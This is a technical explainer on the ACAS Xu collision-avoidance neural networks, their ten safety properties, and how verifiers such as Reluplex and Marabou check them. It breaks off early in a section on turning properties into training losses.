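# Training ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks with property losses and checking them with Marabou

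## The lookup tables, the 45 networks and the ten properties (2016–2017)

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. It tells an aircraft when and how sharply to turn to avoid hitting another. The system's designers first stored its decisions in a very large table of numbers. In 2016 a team from Stanford, Johns Hopkins and Lincoln Laboratory compressed the table into a neural network, and soon afterwards into 45 smaller ones. In 2017 a Stanford group published ten safety properties for those networks and a program to check them. Most of the 45 networks broke at least one property.

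ACAS Xu became a standard test case for neural-network verification because its networks are small and its properties are exact. A verifier is a program that either proves a statement about a network for every input in some region or finds an input where the statement fails. The networks also became a test case for repair. Several groups have retrained them with a property loss, a training penalty that measures how badly the outputs violate a property, and then checked the result with a verifier such as Marabou.

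### What the system decides

ACAS Xu gives one of five instructions, called advisories, to the aircraft that carries it, the "ownship". Clear of conflict (COC) means that no turn is necessary. Weak left (WL) and weak right (WR) are turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left (SL) and strong right (SR) are turns at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven variables that describe the encounter with the other aircraft, the "intruder":

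- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second
- τ, the time in seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- a_prev, the previous advisory

Angles run counter-clockwise from −π to π, so a positive θ means the intruder is to the ownship's left, and a ψ close to π or −π means it is flying in the opposite direction.

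The designers modelled an encounter as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of decisions made in a world that changes partly at random and that the sensors show imperfectly. Collisions carry a cost, and so do disruptive alerts. Dynamic programming then works out what each advisory can be expected to cost from each state onwards. In its simplest form the calculation starts from the immediate cost $C(s,a)$ of advisory $a$ in state $s$ and repeats the update

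$$J_{k+1}(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} J_k(s',a')$$

until the numbers settle. Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the encounter moves to state $s'$. The result is a lookup table with five costs, one per advisory, at every point of a grid of states.

That table filled hundreds of gigabytes. The designers thinned the grid where neighbouring values hardly differed, which shrank it by a factor of 180 and left 120 million states and 600 million numbers. The table still needed more than 2 GB. Modern computers hold that easily, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the practical target for older avionics at under 120 MB.

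It might seem enough to store only the best advisory at each grid point. The system needs the costs as well, because it never knows the state exactly. A filter turns the noisy sensor readings into a set of possible states $s^{(i)}$ with weights $b(s^{(i)})$, and the system picks the advisory with the best weighted total:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_i b(s^{(i)})\,Q(s^{(i)},a)$$

where $Q$ is the table. An advisory that comes second in every possible state can win this sum. Any compressed version therefore has to keep the costs roughly right and also keep the cheapest advisory cheapest.

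### The asymmetric loss

In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues published the first attempts at compression in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, which tested two methods. One merged nearly identical parts of the table. Its most faithful version changed the best advisory in only 0.34% of states but took up 812.6 MB. Even the crudest version, which changed the best advisory in 11.61% of states, took up 172.7 MB. The other method trained a single neural network with seven inputs and about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the costs. The network took up 2.4 MB and changed the best advisory in 2.07% of states.

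Much of that fidelity came from the prediction loss, the penalty for outputs that differ from their targets, which training reduces. Mean squared error, the usual choice, gave accurate costs but poor advisories, because in many states the two lowest-cost advisories have almost the same cost and small errors can reverse their order. Suppose the table lists COC at 10 and WL at 11. Outputs of 10.6 and 10.4 reverse the decision, while outputs of 9.4 and 11.6 preserve it, but every error is 0.6, so squared error penalizes both cases equally. A pure classification loss would distinguish them but would not measure the accuracy of the costs.

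Julian and colleagues kept the squared error and made it lopsided. Write $e_a$ for the predicted cost of advisory $a$ minus its cost in the table. Their loss has the form

$$L = \sum_a w_a\,e_a^2, \qquad w_a = \begin{cases} 4k & \text{if } a \text{ is the table's best advisory and } e_a > 0\\ k & \text{if } a \text{ is any other advisory and } e_a < 0\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $k$ a constant greater than one. Overpricing the best advisory and underpricing a worse one both attract extra punishment, since these are the errors that can change the decision. The factor of four compensates for there being four wrong advisories to every right one. With this loss the network kept 90–94% of the table's turning advisories, against 72–74% with plain squared error.

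The loss mainly preserves which advisory ranks first. Julian and colleagues found that the network's order of the best two advisories differed from the table's in 23.83% of states, and its full order of all five differed in 37.94%. They remark that training gave the network little incentive to keep the other advisories in order. This matters for the safety properties because the one that the networks violate most often concerns the lowest-ranked advisory.

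### From one network to 45

The single network was small but slow. In Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen's tests, it took about 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within the one second between advisories. To reduce the running time, the researchers split the training data by τ, which takes nine values, and by previous advisory, which takes five. They trained a separate small network on each of the 45 parts. Only one of these networks has to run for any given state, and the array was 3% faster than the table.

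The split initially reduced safety. In 10 million simulated encounters, the first array of networks had a near mid-air collision probability of 1.846 × 10⁻⁴, worse than the table's 1.472 × 10⁻⁴. Two changes to the training data lowered the probability to 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, slightly better than the table, although the networks still reversed the direction of a turn more often (a probability of 0.0314 against 0.0270). The paper attributes the networks' advantage over the table to smoothness. When a state falls between grid points, the table has to use the nearest one, whereas a network interpolates.

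The 45 networks that later researchers verify and repair share one design. Each takes the five remaining variables (ρ, θ, ψ, v_own and v_int) and passes them through six hidden layers of 50 units. Every hidden unit applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is five scores, one per advisory, and the lowest score wins. That makes 300 ReLU units and 13,305 adjustable numbers per network. (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen describe an array with 45 units per layer in which the highest score wins, so their account does not match the public networks in every detail.)

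A network's name gives its place in the array. The first index stands for the previous advisory, in the order COC, WL, WR, SL, SR. The second stands for τ, the time until vertical separation is lost, in the order 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. For example, N2,9 is the network used when the previous advisory was weak left and τ is 100 seconds.

### The ten properties

Simulating millions of encounters cannot rule out bad advisories in encounters that fall between the simulated ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to rule these out in *Reluplex*, using a verifier of the same name, and wrote ten properties for it to check. Each property specifies a region of inputs and a requirement that the five scores must meet everywhere in that region. The table lists all ten, with the networks for which Katz and colleagues stated them and the results of their own checks. "Proved"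 means that the property has no counterexample, which would be an input in the region at which the network breaks the property.

| Property | Input region (feet, radians, feet per second) | Required output | Stated for | Reluplex result, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Intruder distant and much slower: ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score is at most 1500 | All 45 networks | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 |
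| φ2 | Same region as φ1 | COC score is not the highest | The 36 networks whose previous advisory is not COC | Proved on 1, violated on 35 |
| φ3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: ρ 1500 to 1800; θ −0.06 to 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC score is not the lowest | All except N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 | Proved on all 42 |
| φ4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower: ρ and θ as in φ3; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1000; v_int 700 to 800 | COC score is not the lowest | All except N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 | Proved on all 42 |
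| φ5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: ρ 250 to 400; θ 0.2 to 0.4; ψ within 0.005 of −π; v_own 100 to 400; v_int 0 to 400 | SR score is the lowest | N1,1 | Proved |
| φ6 | Intruder far away and well off the nose: ρ 12,000 to 62,000; θ at least 0.7 to either side; ψ within 0.005 of −π; v_own 100 to 1200; v_int 0 to 1200 | COC score is the lowest | N1,1 | Proved |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: ρ 0 to 60,760; every θ and ψ; v_own 100 to 1200; v_int 0 to 1200 | Neither SL nor SR has the lowest score | N1,9 | Timed out |
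| φ8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory WL: ρ 0 to 60,760; θ −π to −0.75π; ψ −0.1 to 0.1; both speeds 600 to 1200 | WL or COC has the lowest score | N2,9 | Violated |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory WR: ρ 2000 to 7000; θ −0.4 to −0.14; ψ within 0.01 of −π; v_own 100 to 150; v_int 0 to 150 | SL score is the lowest | N3,3 | Proved |
| φ10 | Intruder far away: ρ 36,000 to 60,760; θ 0.7 to π; ψ within 0.01 of −π; v_own 900 to 1200; v_int 600 to 1200 | COC score is the lowest | N4,5 | Proved |

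Eight of the ten properties, φ3 to φ10, are about the advisory the aircraft receives. The network selects the advisory with the lowest score, so "the COC score is not the lowest" means it must select some turn, and "the SR score is the lowest" means it must select a strong right. φ3 and φ4 do not specify which turn is correct, so a network that always selected "strong left" would satisfy both.

φ2 is about ranking. It says that COC must never be the least advised of the five when the intruder is more than 55,947 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and nearly standing still. This is a weak demand. A network can satisfy φ2 and still order a needless turn, as long as it rates some other turn even lower than COC. A network that breaks φ2 at some input certainly orders a needless turn there, because an advisory in last place cannot also be in first.

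φ1 alone limits the size of a score. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, leave it out of their work for that reason: the other nine properties concern only the order of the scores, and one can rescale all of a network's scores without changing a single advisory. They do think that order below first place is worth constraining, given that ACAS Xu sums scores over several possible states before it decides.

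The limit in φ1 also looks very loose. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the CAISAR verification platform, converts the limit of 1500 into the networks' rescaled output units, which gives about 3.99. Julian and colleagues had rescaled the table's values to an average of zero and a range of one before training. If the public networks follow the same convention, a COC score violates φ1 only if it is several times further from the average than any value in the table.

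None of the ten properties states that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues checked for unnecessary turns, inconsistent advisories inside a region that should be uniform, and strong turns when there is plenty of time. They left for future work a proof that following the advisories keeps aircraft apart. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, describe the properties as a sanity check, which seems a fair description. Some of the properties cover tiny regions. For example, φ3 covers a 300-foot band of distances and less than seven degrees of bearing.

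### What Reluplex found

Reluplex searches for a counterexample to the property. It treats the network's weighted sums as linear equations and each ReLU as a separate constraint. It starts from an assignment of values that breaks some of these constraints and repairs them step by step with an extended form of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. If one ReLU needs fixing five times, the program splits the problem into two cases, one where that unit passes its input on and one where it outputs zero. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds. With 300 ReLUs there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases, but Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, they didn't need to split on the rest.

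Verification was still slow. The 41 proofs of φ1 took about 110 hours in total, and the single proof of φ6 took 50 hours. Reluplex timed out on φ7, which covers almost the whole input space of its network.

The results cover 171 property-network pairs. Reluplex proved that the property holds for 130 pairs, reported violations in 36 and timed out on five. Of the 36 violations, 35 are of φ2.

Katz and colleagues later concluded that the behaviour in those 35 cases was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory and, after a turn, may advise another turn even for a distant intruder. Part of that bias may come from the table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen describe a penalty that the table adds to COC whenever the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4000 feet of each other if both flew straight on. The penalty applies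 in a band that extends far from the ownship, and a fast aircraft heading for a nearly stationary one 17 kilometres away could well be inside it.

The networks' developers took the φ8 violation more seriously. At the counterexample, N2,9 disagreed with the lookup table, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulation, and they planned to retrain the network. This was the only violation they wanted to fix, yet most of the later repair literature measures its success on φ2, a property whose authors had excused the failures. φ2 is still useful for testing repair methods because it is a precise requirement that many networks break, but repairing a network to satisfy it is weak evidence of a safer aircraft.

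### Thirty-four or thirty-six unsafe networks

Later papers disagree about how many of the 45 networks are unsafe. Leino and colleagues report 36 unsafe and nine safe, and attribute the count to Reluplex. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) works with 34 unsafe networks.

The gap of two comes from a bug in Reluplex. Katz and colleagues had warned that Reluplex's answers are not absolutely guaranteed to be correct, because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced a faster verifier called Neurify, reports that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples to φ2 on two networks that satisfy it. Correcting this lowers the number of networks that violate φ2 from 35 to 33. *SpecRepair* also lists 33 violating networks, and the three missing from the 36 in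 φ2's scope are N3,3, N4,2 and N5,3. One of these must be the network on which Reluplex had proved φ2, and the other two must be those with false counterexamples.

The remaining unsafe network is N1,9, which breaks φ7. Reluplex timed out on that property, but Neurify finished checking it in under ten minutes. N2,9 breaks both φ2 and φ8, so its φ8 violation does not add to the total. The correct count is therefore 33 plus one, or 34, and including the two false alarms raises it to 36. Reluplex's published results alone show 36 violations across 35 networks, so whoever first wrote 36 either added N1,9 from a later source or counted N2,9 twice.

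φ1 contributes no unsafe networks at all. Neurify completed every ACAS Xu check without a timeout, including the four instances of φ1 that Reluplex had left undecided, and no φ1 violation appears in Bauer-Marquart and colleagues' list.

Both counts assume the scope that Katz and colleagues gave each property, and many later studies use a wider one. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports a benchmark that checks φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, 186 instances in all. The wider scope adds N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 for φ3 and φ4. These networks handle cases where the last advisory was COC and at least 60 seconds remain before vertical separation is lost. "Clear of conflict" may then be a sensible answer even with an intruder straight ahead, which is presumably why Katz and colleagues exempted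 them. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some networks violate φ3 and φ4. Reluplex had proved both properties on the other 42 networks, so the violations can only be in the three exempted ones. A paper that counts those networks as unsafe is applying the properties outside their original scope.

φ2 has stayed expensive to check exactly. The experiments in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) used an exact method on a computing cluster with a limit of 48 hours per run, and three of the φ2 runs still timed out.

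### The missing training data

Julian and colleagues' networks are public, but their training data has never been released. When Jia and Rinard asked, Julian and colleagues replied that they could not provide the training data or source code for regulatory reasons. They suggested using HorizontalCAS, an open-source program that generates similar tables.

HorizontalCAS is a poor substitute for this purpose. Its networks take three inputs, because it fixes the two speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. Jia and Rinard modified the program to let both speeds vary, but their grid of speeds stopped at 200. φ1 and φ2 apply only to ownship speeds of at least 1145, and φ3 only to those of at least 980. They tested only φ9, the property most compatible with the new table.

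Anyone retraining the original 45 networks therefore needs another source of targets for the prediction loss. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues drew random inputs, recorded the original network's scores on them, and used those scores both as training targets and to test accuracy. Accuracy in their experiments therefore means agreement between the repaired network and the unsafe original on random inputs. If the original differs from the lookup table somewhere outside the regions the properties cover, a repair that copies the error scores higher than one that corrects it.

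## How Marabou checks an ACAS Xu property (2019 onwards)

Reluplex's results apply only to the exact weights it checked, so every property has to be checked again after retraining. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, was first released in 2019 by a team that included all five Reluplex authors. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version as a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex. Wu, Isac and colleagues have since replaced most of its parts, but Marabou still expresses a violation of the property as a set of constraints and searches for a solution.

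### From a property to a query

Marabou determines whether any choice of values satisfies a list of constraints. To check a property, the user lists constraints that describe the network, the property's input region and the negation of the required output. A solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds. Verification papers call the result SAT (satisfiable) if there is a solution and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if there is none.

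Every hidden unit gets a variable $b$ for its weighted sum and a variable $f$ for its output. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, a newer verifier built on Marabou, describe a third variable, $a = f - b$, which can never be negative. If the unit passes its input on, $a$ is zero. If the unit is switched off, $f$ is zero. The whole network then becomes

$$A x = c, \qquad l \le x \le u, \qquad f_j = \max(0, b_j)\ \text{ for every hidden unit } j$$

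where $x$ lists all the variables, $A$ and $c$ hold the weights and biases, and $l$ and $u$ are lower and upper bounds. For one ACAS Xu network, with five inputs, 300 hidden units and five outputs, that makes 910 variables, 605 linear equations and 300 ReLU constraints. Everything except the ReLU constraints is ordinary linear programming, which computers do quickly.

φ2 fits this format easily. It requires that the COC score is not the highest, so a violation means that COC scores at least as high as every other advisory:

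$$y_{COC} \ge y_{WL}, \quad y_{COC} \ge y_{WR}, \quad y_{COC} \ge y_{SL}, \quad y_{COC} \ge y_{SR}$$

All four inequalities have to hold at once, and a list of constraints already means "all of these at once". The user adds them to the network's equations, adds the bounds on distance and speed, and runs one query per network. (A tie for the highest score counts as a violation.)

φ7 is more awkward. It forbids both strong turns, so a network breaks it if SL has the lowest score *or* SR does, and a plain list of linear constraints cannot express "or". The simplest solution is to run two queries, one for each strong turn. φ7 holds only if both come back UNSAT, while a single SAT refutes it. φ8 needs three queries, because a violation means that WR, SL or SR scores no higher than both COC and WL. φ6 needs eight: the intruder can be on either side, and on each side any of four turns might score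 as low as COC.

The cases can also be combined into one query. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) builds the "or" into the network. To check whether $y_2 > y_1$ or $y_2 > y_3$, it adds two units that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2 - y_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2 - y_3)$, and tests whether their sum is positive. Marabou 2.0 also accepts a disjunction directly as a constraint. With a time limit of one hour per query, φ8 gets three hours in total if it is split into three queries, but only one hour if they are combined.

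### The wrong units

The published properties use feet, radians and feet per second, but the networks do not. Each public network file lists a mean and a range for every input, and the network expects the input minus the mean, divided by the range. For distance, these are 19,791.091 and 60,261 feet. The odd-looking threshold in φ1 and φ2 then becomes a round number:

$$\frac{55{,}947.691 - 19{,}791.091}{60{,}261} = 0.6$$

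In the same way, the ownship speed of 1145 becomes 0.45 and the intruder speed of 60 becomes −0.45.

If someone forgets this step and enters 55,947.691 as the bound, Marabou will still give a correct answer, but for an intruder roughly a million kilometres away, and nothing in its output will look wrong. The five scores share one mean and one range, so φ1's limit is the only output value that needs converting.

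Wu and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the general difficulty that people state properties in the terms of the problem, while verifiers work on normalized vectors. They point to Vehicle, a specification language that uses Marabou as its default verifier, as a way to bridge this gap.

### Bounds, splits and three possible endings

Once it has a query, Marabou works roughly as follows.

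1. It pushes the input ranges through the equations to get a range for every variable. If a unit's weighted sum can only be positive, then $f = b$; if it can only be negative, then $f = 0$. Either way, the ReLU constraint turns into a linear one and stops mattering.
2. It tightens the ranges. Simple interval arithmetic treats a unit's inputs as if they varied independently, so the ranges swell from layer to layer. By default, Marabou uses a method known as DeepPoly or CROWN, which bounds each unit by linear functions of earlier units and so keeps track of some of the dependence.
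3. It replaces each remaining ReLU with a looser linear description and looks for a solution. If even the loosened problem has none, this branch of the search is finished. Otherwise a procedure called DeepSoI adds up how badly the current values break the true ReLU constraints and tries to bring the total down. A total of zero means a genuine solution.
4. If that fails, it picks the ReLU that seems to contribute most to the total and splits the problem in two. In one branch the unit is on and in the other it is off. Each branch goes back to step 2 with tighter bounds.

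The search can find a solution, which is a counterexample to the property, or reach a contradiction in every branch, which proves the property. It can also time out before doing either.

A toy network from Isac and colleagues is small enough to do by hand. It has three inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2), \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 i_2 + i_3), \qquad o = f_2 - f_1$$

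The query checks whether the output can be −2 or lower. The second unit's sum is never negative, so that unit is always on and needs no split. The first unit needs a split. If it is off, $o = f_2$, which is at least 0. If it is on, $o = 3 i_2 + i_3 - i_1$, which is at least −1. Both branches contradict $o \le -2$, so the answer is UNSAT. An ACAS Xu query is solved the same way, but with 300 units that might need a split.

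Marabou also has a "split-and-conquer" mode, which divides a query into parts and distributes them across processors. For networks with ten inputs or fewer, such as those in ACAS Xu, it divides the input ranges by default. For larger networks, it divides on the ReLUs.

Most of this list is newer than 2019. DeepSoI has replaced the Reluplex procedure as the default method, and the layer-by-layer analysis in step 2 has its own new module. Version 2.0 also splits by changing bounds on $a$ or $f$ instead of adding equations, as the older code did. Wu and colleagues report that this change alone cut the linear solver's running time by more than half. They compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, with one processor core, 8 GB of memory and one hour for each query. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Some of the queries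 used ACAS Xu networks, but they concerned patterns of activity inside the network rather than any of the ten properties, so the speed-up on φ1 to φ10 could be larger or smaller.

### Marabou's record on the original networks

The published results on the unmodified networks come from different versions of Marabou, different machines and very different time limits.

Elboher and colleagues compared an early version of Marabou with their own method, which merges units to shrink a network before checking it. They checked two properties about distant intruders on all 45 networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query. Plain Marabou solved 35 of the 90 queries and the merging method solved 58. On the queries that both solved, plain Marabou's median time was 63,671 seconds, or almost 18 hours. They do not state what hardware they used.

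The same networks were much easier to check near a single point. Elboher and colleagues also ran 900 robustness queries, which ask whether a small change to a given input can push the second-best advisory ahead of the best. Plain Marabou solved 893 of them, taking a median of about 15 seconds on those that both methods solved. Difficulty depends heavily on the size of the input region, presumably because the bounds for a small region fix most of the ReLUs before splitting starts.

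In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared their verifier with several others on φ3 and φ4. They used four cores of a desktop with an Intel i7-6700 processor and 64 GB of memory. They left out φ1 and φ2, partly because of the long running times. All five exact methods in the table gave the same result for each property: 42 networks satisfy it and three violate it.

| Method | φ3, total seconds | φ4, total seconds | Queries over one hour (φ3, φ4) |
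|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 28,454 | 11,880 | 2, 0 |
| Marabou | 19,466 | 8,470 | 1, 0 |
| Marabou, split-and-conquer | 111,880 | 25,110 | 3, 2 |
| ReluVal | 416 | 27 | 0, 0 |
| NNV, exact method | 1,371 | 470 | 0, 0 |

Marabou was faster than Reluplex but far slower than ReluVal, an interval-based verifier. Its parallel mode was even slower, taking more than ten hours on one φ3 query. The three networks that violate the property, N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9, are the ones exempted from it.

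The text of this comparison defines SAT as "safe" and UNSAT as "unsafe", which would make 42 of the 45 networks unsafe. The table uses the labels in their usual, opposite sense, and the paper's discussion of its results agrees with the table.

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, allows much less time. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports a limit of 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, which comes from dividing the six hours allowed per benchmark by 186. Marabou ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no graphics card, and came third of eight. It solved 1,394 instances across all twelve benchmarks in the main track, with 690 proofs and 704 counterexamples. At most 186 of these instances can be from ACAS Xu.

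Marabou had come second the year before with the same version of its code. Wu and colleagues list its 2023 result as 594 solved instances, but *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* gives 594.1 as its overall score, so the figure is not a count of instances.

Marabou last entered the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2024. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) do not list it among the entrants, although the 2026 competition still had an ACAS Xu benchmark. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that can use graphics cards, won in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

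### Certificates for proofs

Marabou, like Reluplex and most other verifiers, uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can produce a false counterexample or a false proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that a false counterexample is easy to catch by running the input through the network and looking at the outputs. A false proof is harder to detect because an UNSAT result alone includes nothing to check.

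*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added checkable proofs to Marabou. Marabou can now record the tree of splits it made and, for each leaf, a list of multipliers, one for each equation. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding the results gives a single equation that the variables' bounds make impossible to satisfy. Farkas's lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list exists whenever the linear constraints at a leaf contradict each other.

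In the toy network, take the branch where the first unit is on. Its five equations define $b_1$, $b_2$, $o$, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a suitable combination of them is

$$i_1 - 3 i_2 - i_3 + a_1 - a_2 + o = 0$$

The first unit is on, so $a_1 = 0$. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, $a_2$ is never negative, and the query requires $o \le -2$. The left side is therefore at most $1 - 2 = -1$, so it can never equal zero. A checker can confirm this using only multiplication and addition, without repeating the search. Avoiding division makes the check less sensitive to rounding.

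The 2022 experiments tested four properties on each of the 45 networks, for a total of 180 queries. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of them, with proofs containing more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker fully confirmed 97 of these queries and rejected 77 leaves in the other 16. cvc5, an independent solver with exact arithmetic, then showed that all 77 rejected leaves were UNSAT, taking under 20 seconds for each. All 113 verdicts were therefore correct, although some of the certificates were wrong. Recording the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average.

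Some of the other 67 queries are not violations. If the four properties were φ1 to φ4, the property holds in at least 132 of the 180 queries: φ1 on all 45 networks, φ3 and φ4 on 42 each, and φ2 on at least three. Marabou would then have failed to prove at least 19 of those 132.

Certificates leave several gaps:

- They do not cover preprocessing. If Marabou makes a mistake in the first step, when it simplifies the query, the certificate will be a valid proof about the wrong query. Isac and colleagues list this as future work.
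- They work with only some of Marabou's features. The 2022 experiments switched off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet record their reasoning, and in version 2.0 the parallel mode still could not produce certificates.
- They can become very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units.
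- The checker is also a program and can have bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes one that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness, but Isac and colleagues say it lacks support for basic optimizations, which limits it to small networks.

PICID instead writes its proofs in a standard format that an existing independent checker can read. More than 99% of the proofs passed. PICID gave a wrong answer on one query, and the failed check showed which steps might have caused it.

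### When two scores almost tie

Even a perfect certificate applies to the network in exact arithmetic, while the aircraft would run it in floating point. The difference matters only where two scores are nearly equal, because a tiny error can then reverse their ranking. Two programs running the same network may also get slightly different scores because they add the same numbers in a different order.

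Earlier editions of the competition accepted a counterexample if it broke the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one verifier could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both would count as right. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly inside the region. If the outputs violate the property only with a tolerance of up to 0.0001, the entrant still gets its points, but the organizers do not use the result to mark another verifier's proof as wrong.

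Repaired networks may be especially prone to such near-ties, because a repair that stops as soon as a violation disappears doesn't push the two scores any further apart. For these networks, proving that the right score wins by some margin would be more useful than proving only that it wins.

### What a timeout means

A timeout means that Marabou did not finish its search. Ten hours of searching without finding a counterexample does not show that one is unlikely to exist, because Marabou works through the region branch by branch instead of sampling it evenly. A counterexample may be in a branch it has not reached.

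Of the properties on which Reluplex timed out, φ1 turned out to hold on all four networks and φ7 turned out to be violated. The timeouts themselves did not indicate whether a property held.

An answer of "unknown" doesn't show whether a network satisfies the property. Tran and colleagues also tested a fast approximate method, which proved φ3 on 29 networks in 52 seconds and returned "unknown" on the other 16. The exact methods showed that 13 of those 16 satisfy φ3 and three violate it. It would be badly wrong to count all 16 as unsafe, or to leave them out and report that the method found no violations. The competition gives zero points for a timeout or an "unknown", ten for a correct answer and minus 150 for a wrong one, which seems about right.

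This is also why one cannot pool results from different time limits. More time can only move queries from undecided to proved or violated. A team that gives each query 20 hours will tend to report more proofs and more violations than a team that gives each query 116 seconds, even if both check identical networks. At least half of the queries used to calculate the 18-hour median in Elboher and colleagues would have timed out under a 116-second limit on the same machine.

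The competition's 116-second limit is less strict than it looks when compared with a run on one core, because 64 processors can do about two hours of single-processor work in that time.

If a paper reports the running time of every query, readers can apply a shorter time limit themselves. For example, in the results of Tran and colleagues, plain Marabou decides φ3 for 45 networks, which drops to 44 with a one-hour limit. Without those times, a count of "verified" networks means little unless the paper also gives the number of violations, the number left undecided, the time limit, the machine and the version of the verifier.

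## How a safety property becomes a training loss

A verifier reports whether a property holds, but training requires a number, called the loss, that falls gradually as the violation gets smaller. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A verdict of "violated" doesn't show which way to move the weights. Training a network on φ2 therefore requires replacing "the COC score is not the highest" with a formula for how far the scores are from meeting that condition.

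### The joint objective

A network could satisfy φ2 by giving COC the lowest score everywhere, but it would then never order a turn. For this reason the property loss is only one part of the training objective, and the prediction loss is the other. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, combine the two. For a fixed input region $B$, their objective amounts to

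$$\min_\theta \left[\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L_{\text{pred}}(f_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x' \in B} L_{\text{prop}}(f_\theta(x')) \;\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for its five scores at input $x$, and $y$ for the target scores. The first term is the average prediction loss over the training data. The second is the property loss at the worst input anywhere in the region, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.

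Because the objective has a maximum inside a minimum, training alternates between two steps. The first holds the weights fixed and searches for the input in $B$ where the network violates the property most. The second holds that input fixed and uses gradient descent on the weights to lower both terms. The search is then repeated, because the worst input for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović et al., 2019) describes this as a game between an optimizer that proposes weights and an adversary that looks for counterexamples.

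If $\lambda$ is too small, the network still violates the property after training, and if it is too large, the scores move away from their targets. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) reset $\lambda$ during training so that the property term always has half as much influence on the network's weights as the prediction term. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues give each counterexample its own weight in the loss, which starts at 1 and doubles after every round of training that fails to remove the counterexample.

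Satisfying the property usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The 2025 framework paper uses φ2 as an example but reports no ACAS Xu experiment, because the training data is not public. Flinkow and colleagues trained a controller for a gliding drone instead. One property required a moderate control output whenever the drone was close to its intended path and at a suitable pitch. When the controller was trained without a property loss, an automated search found a violation in every test case. When it was trained with one, the search found none in 95% of cases, but the controller's prediction error nearly tripled.

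### Why the regions are fixed boxes

Training against worst-case inputs became popular in image recognition, where the region is usually a small cube around each training image. Every pixel may change by at most ε, and the label should stay the same. Because each region is centered on a training image, the property doesn't cover images far from the training set.

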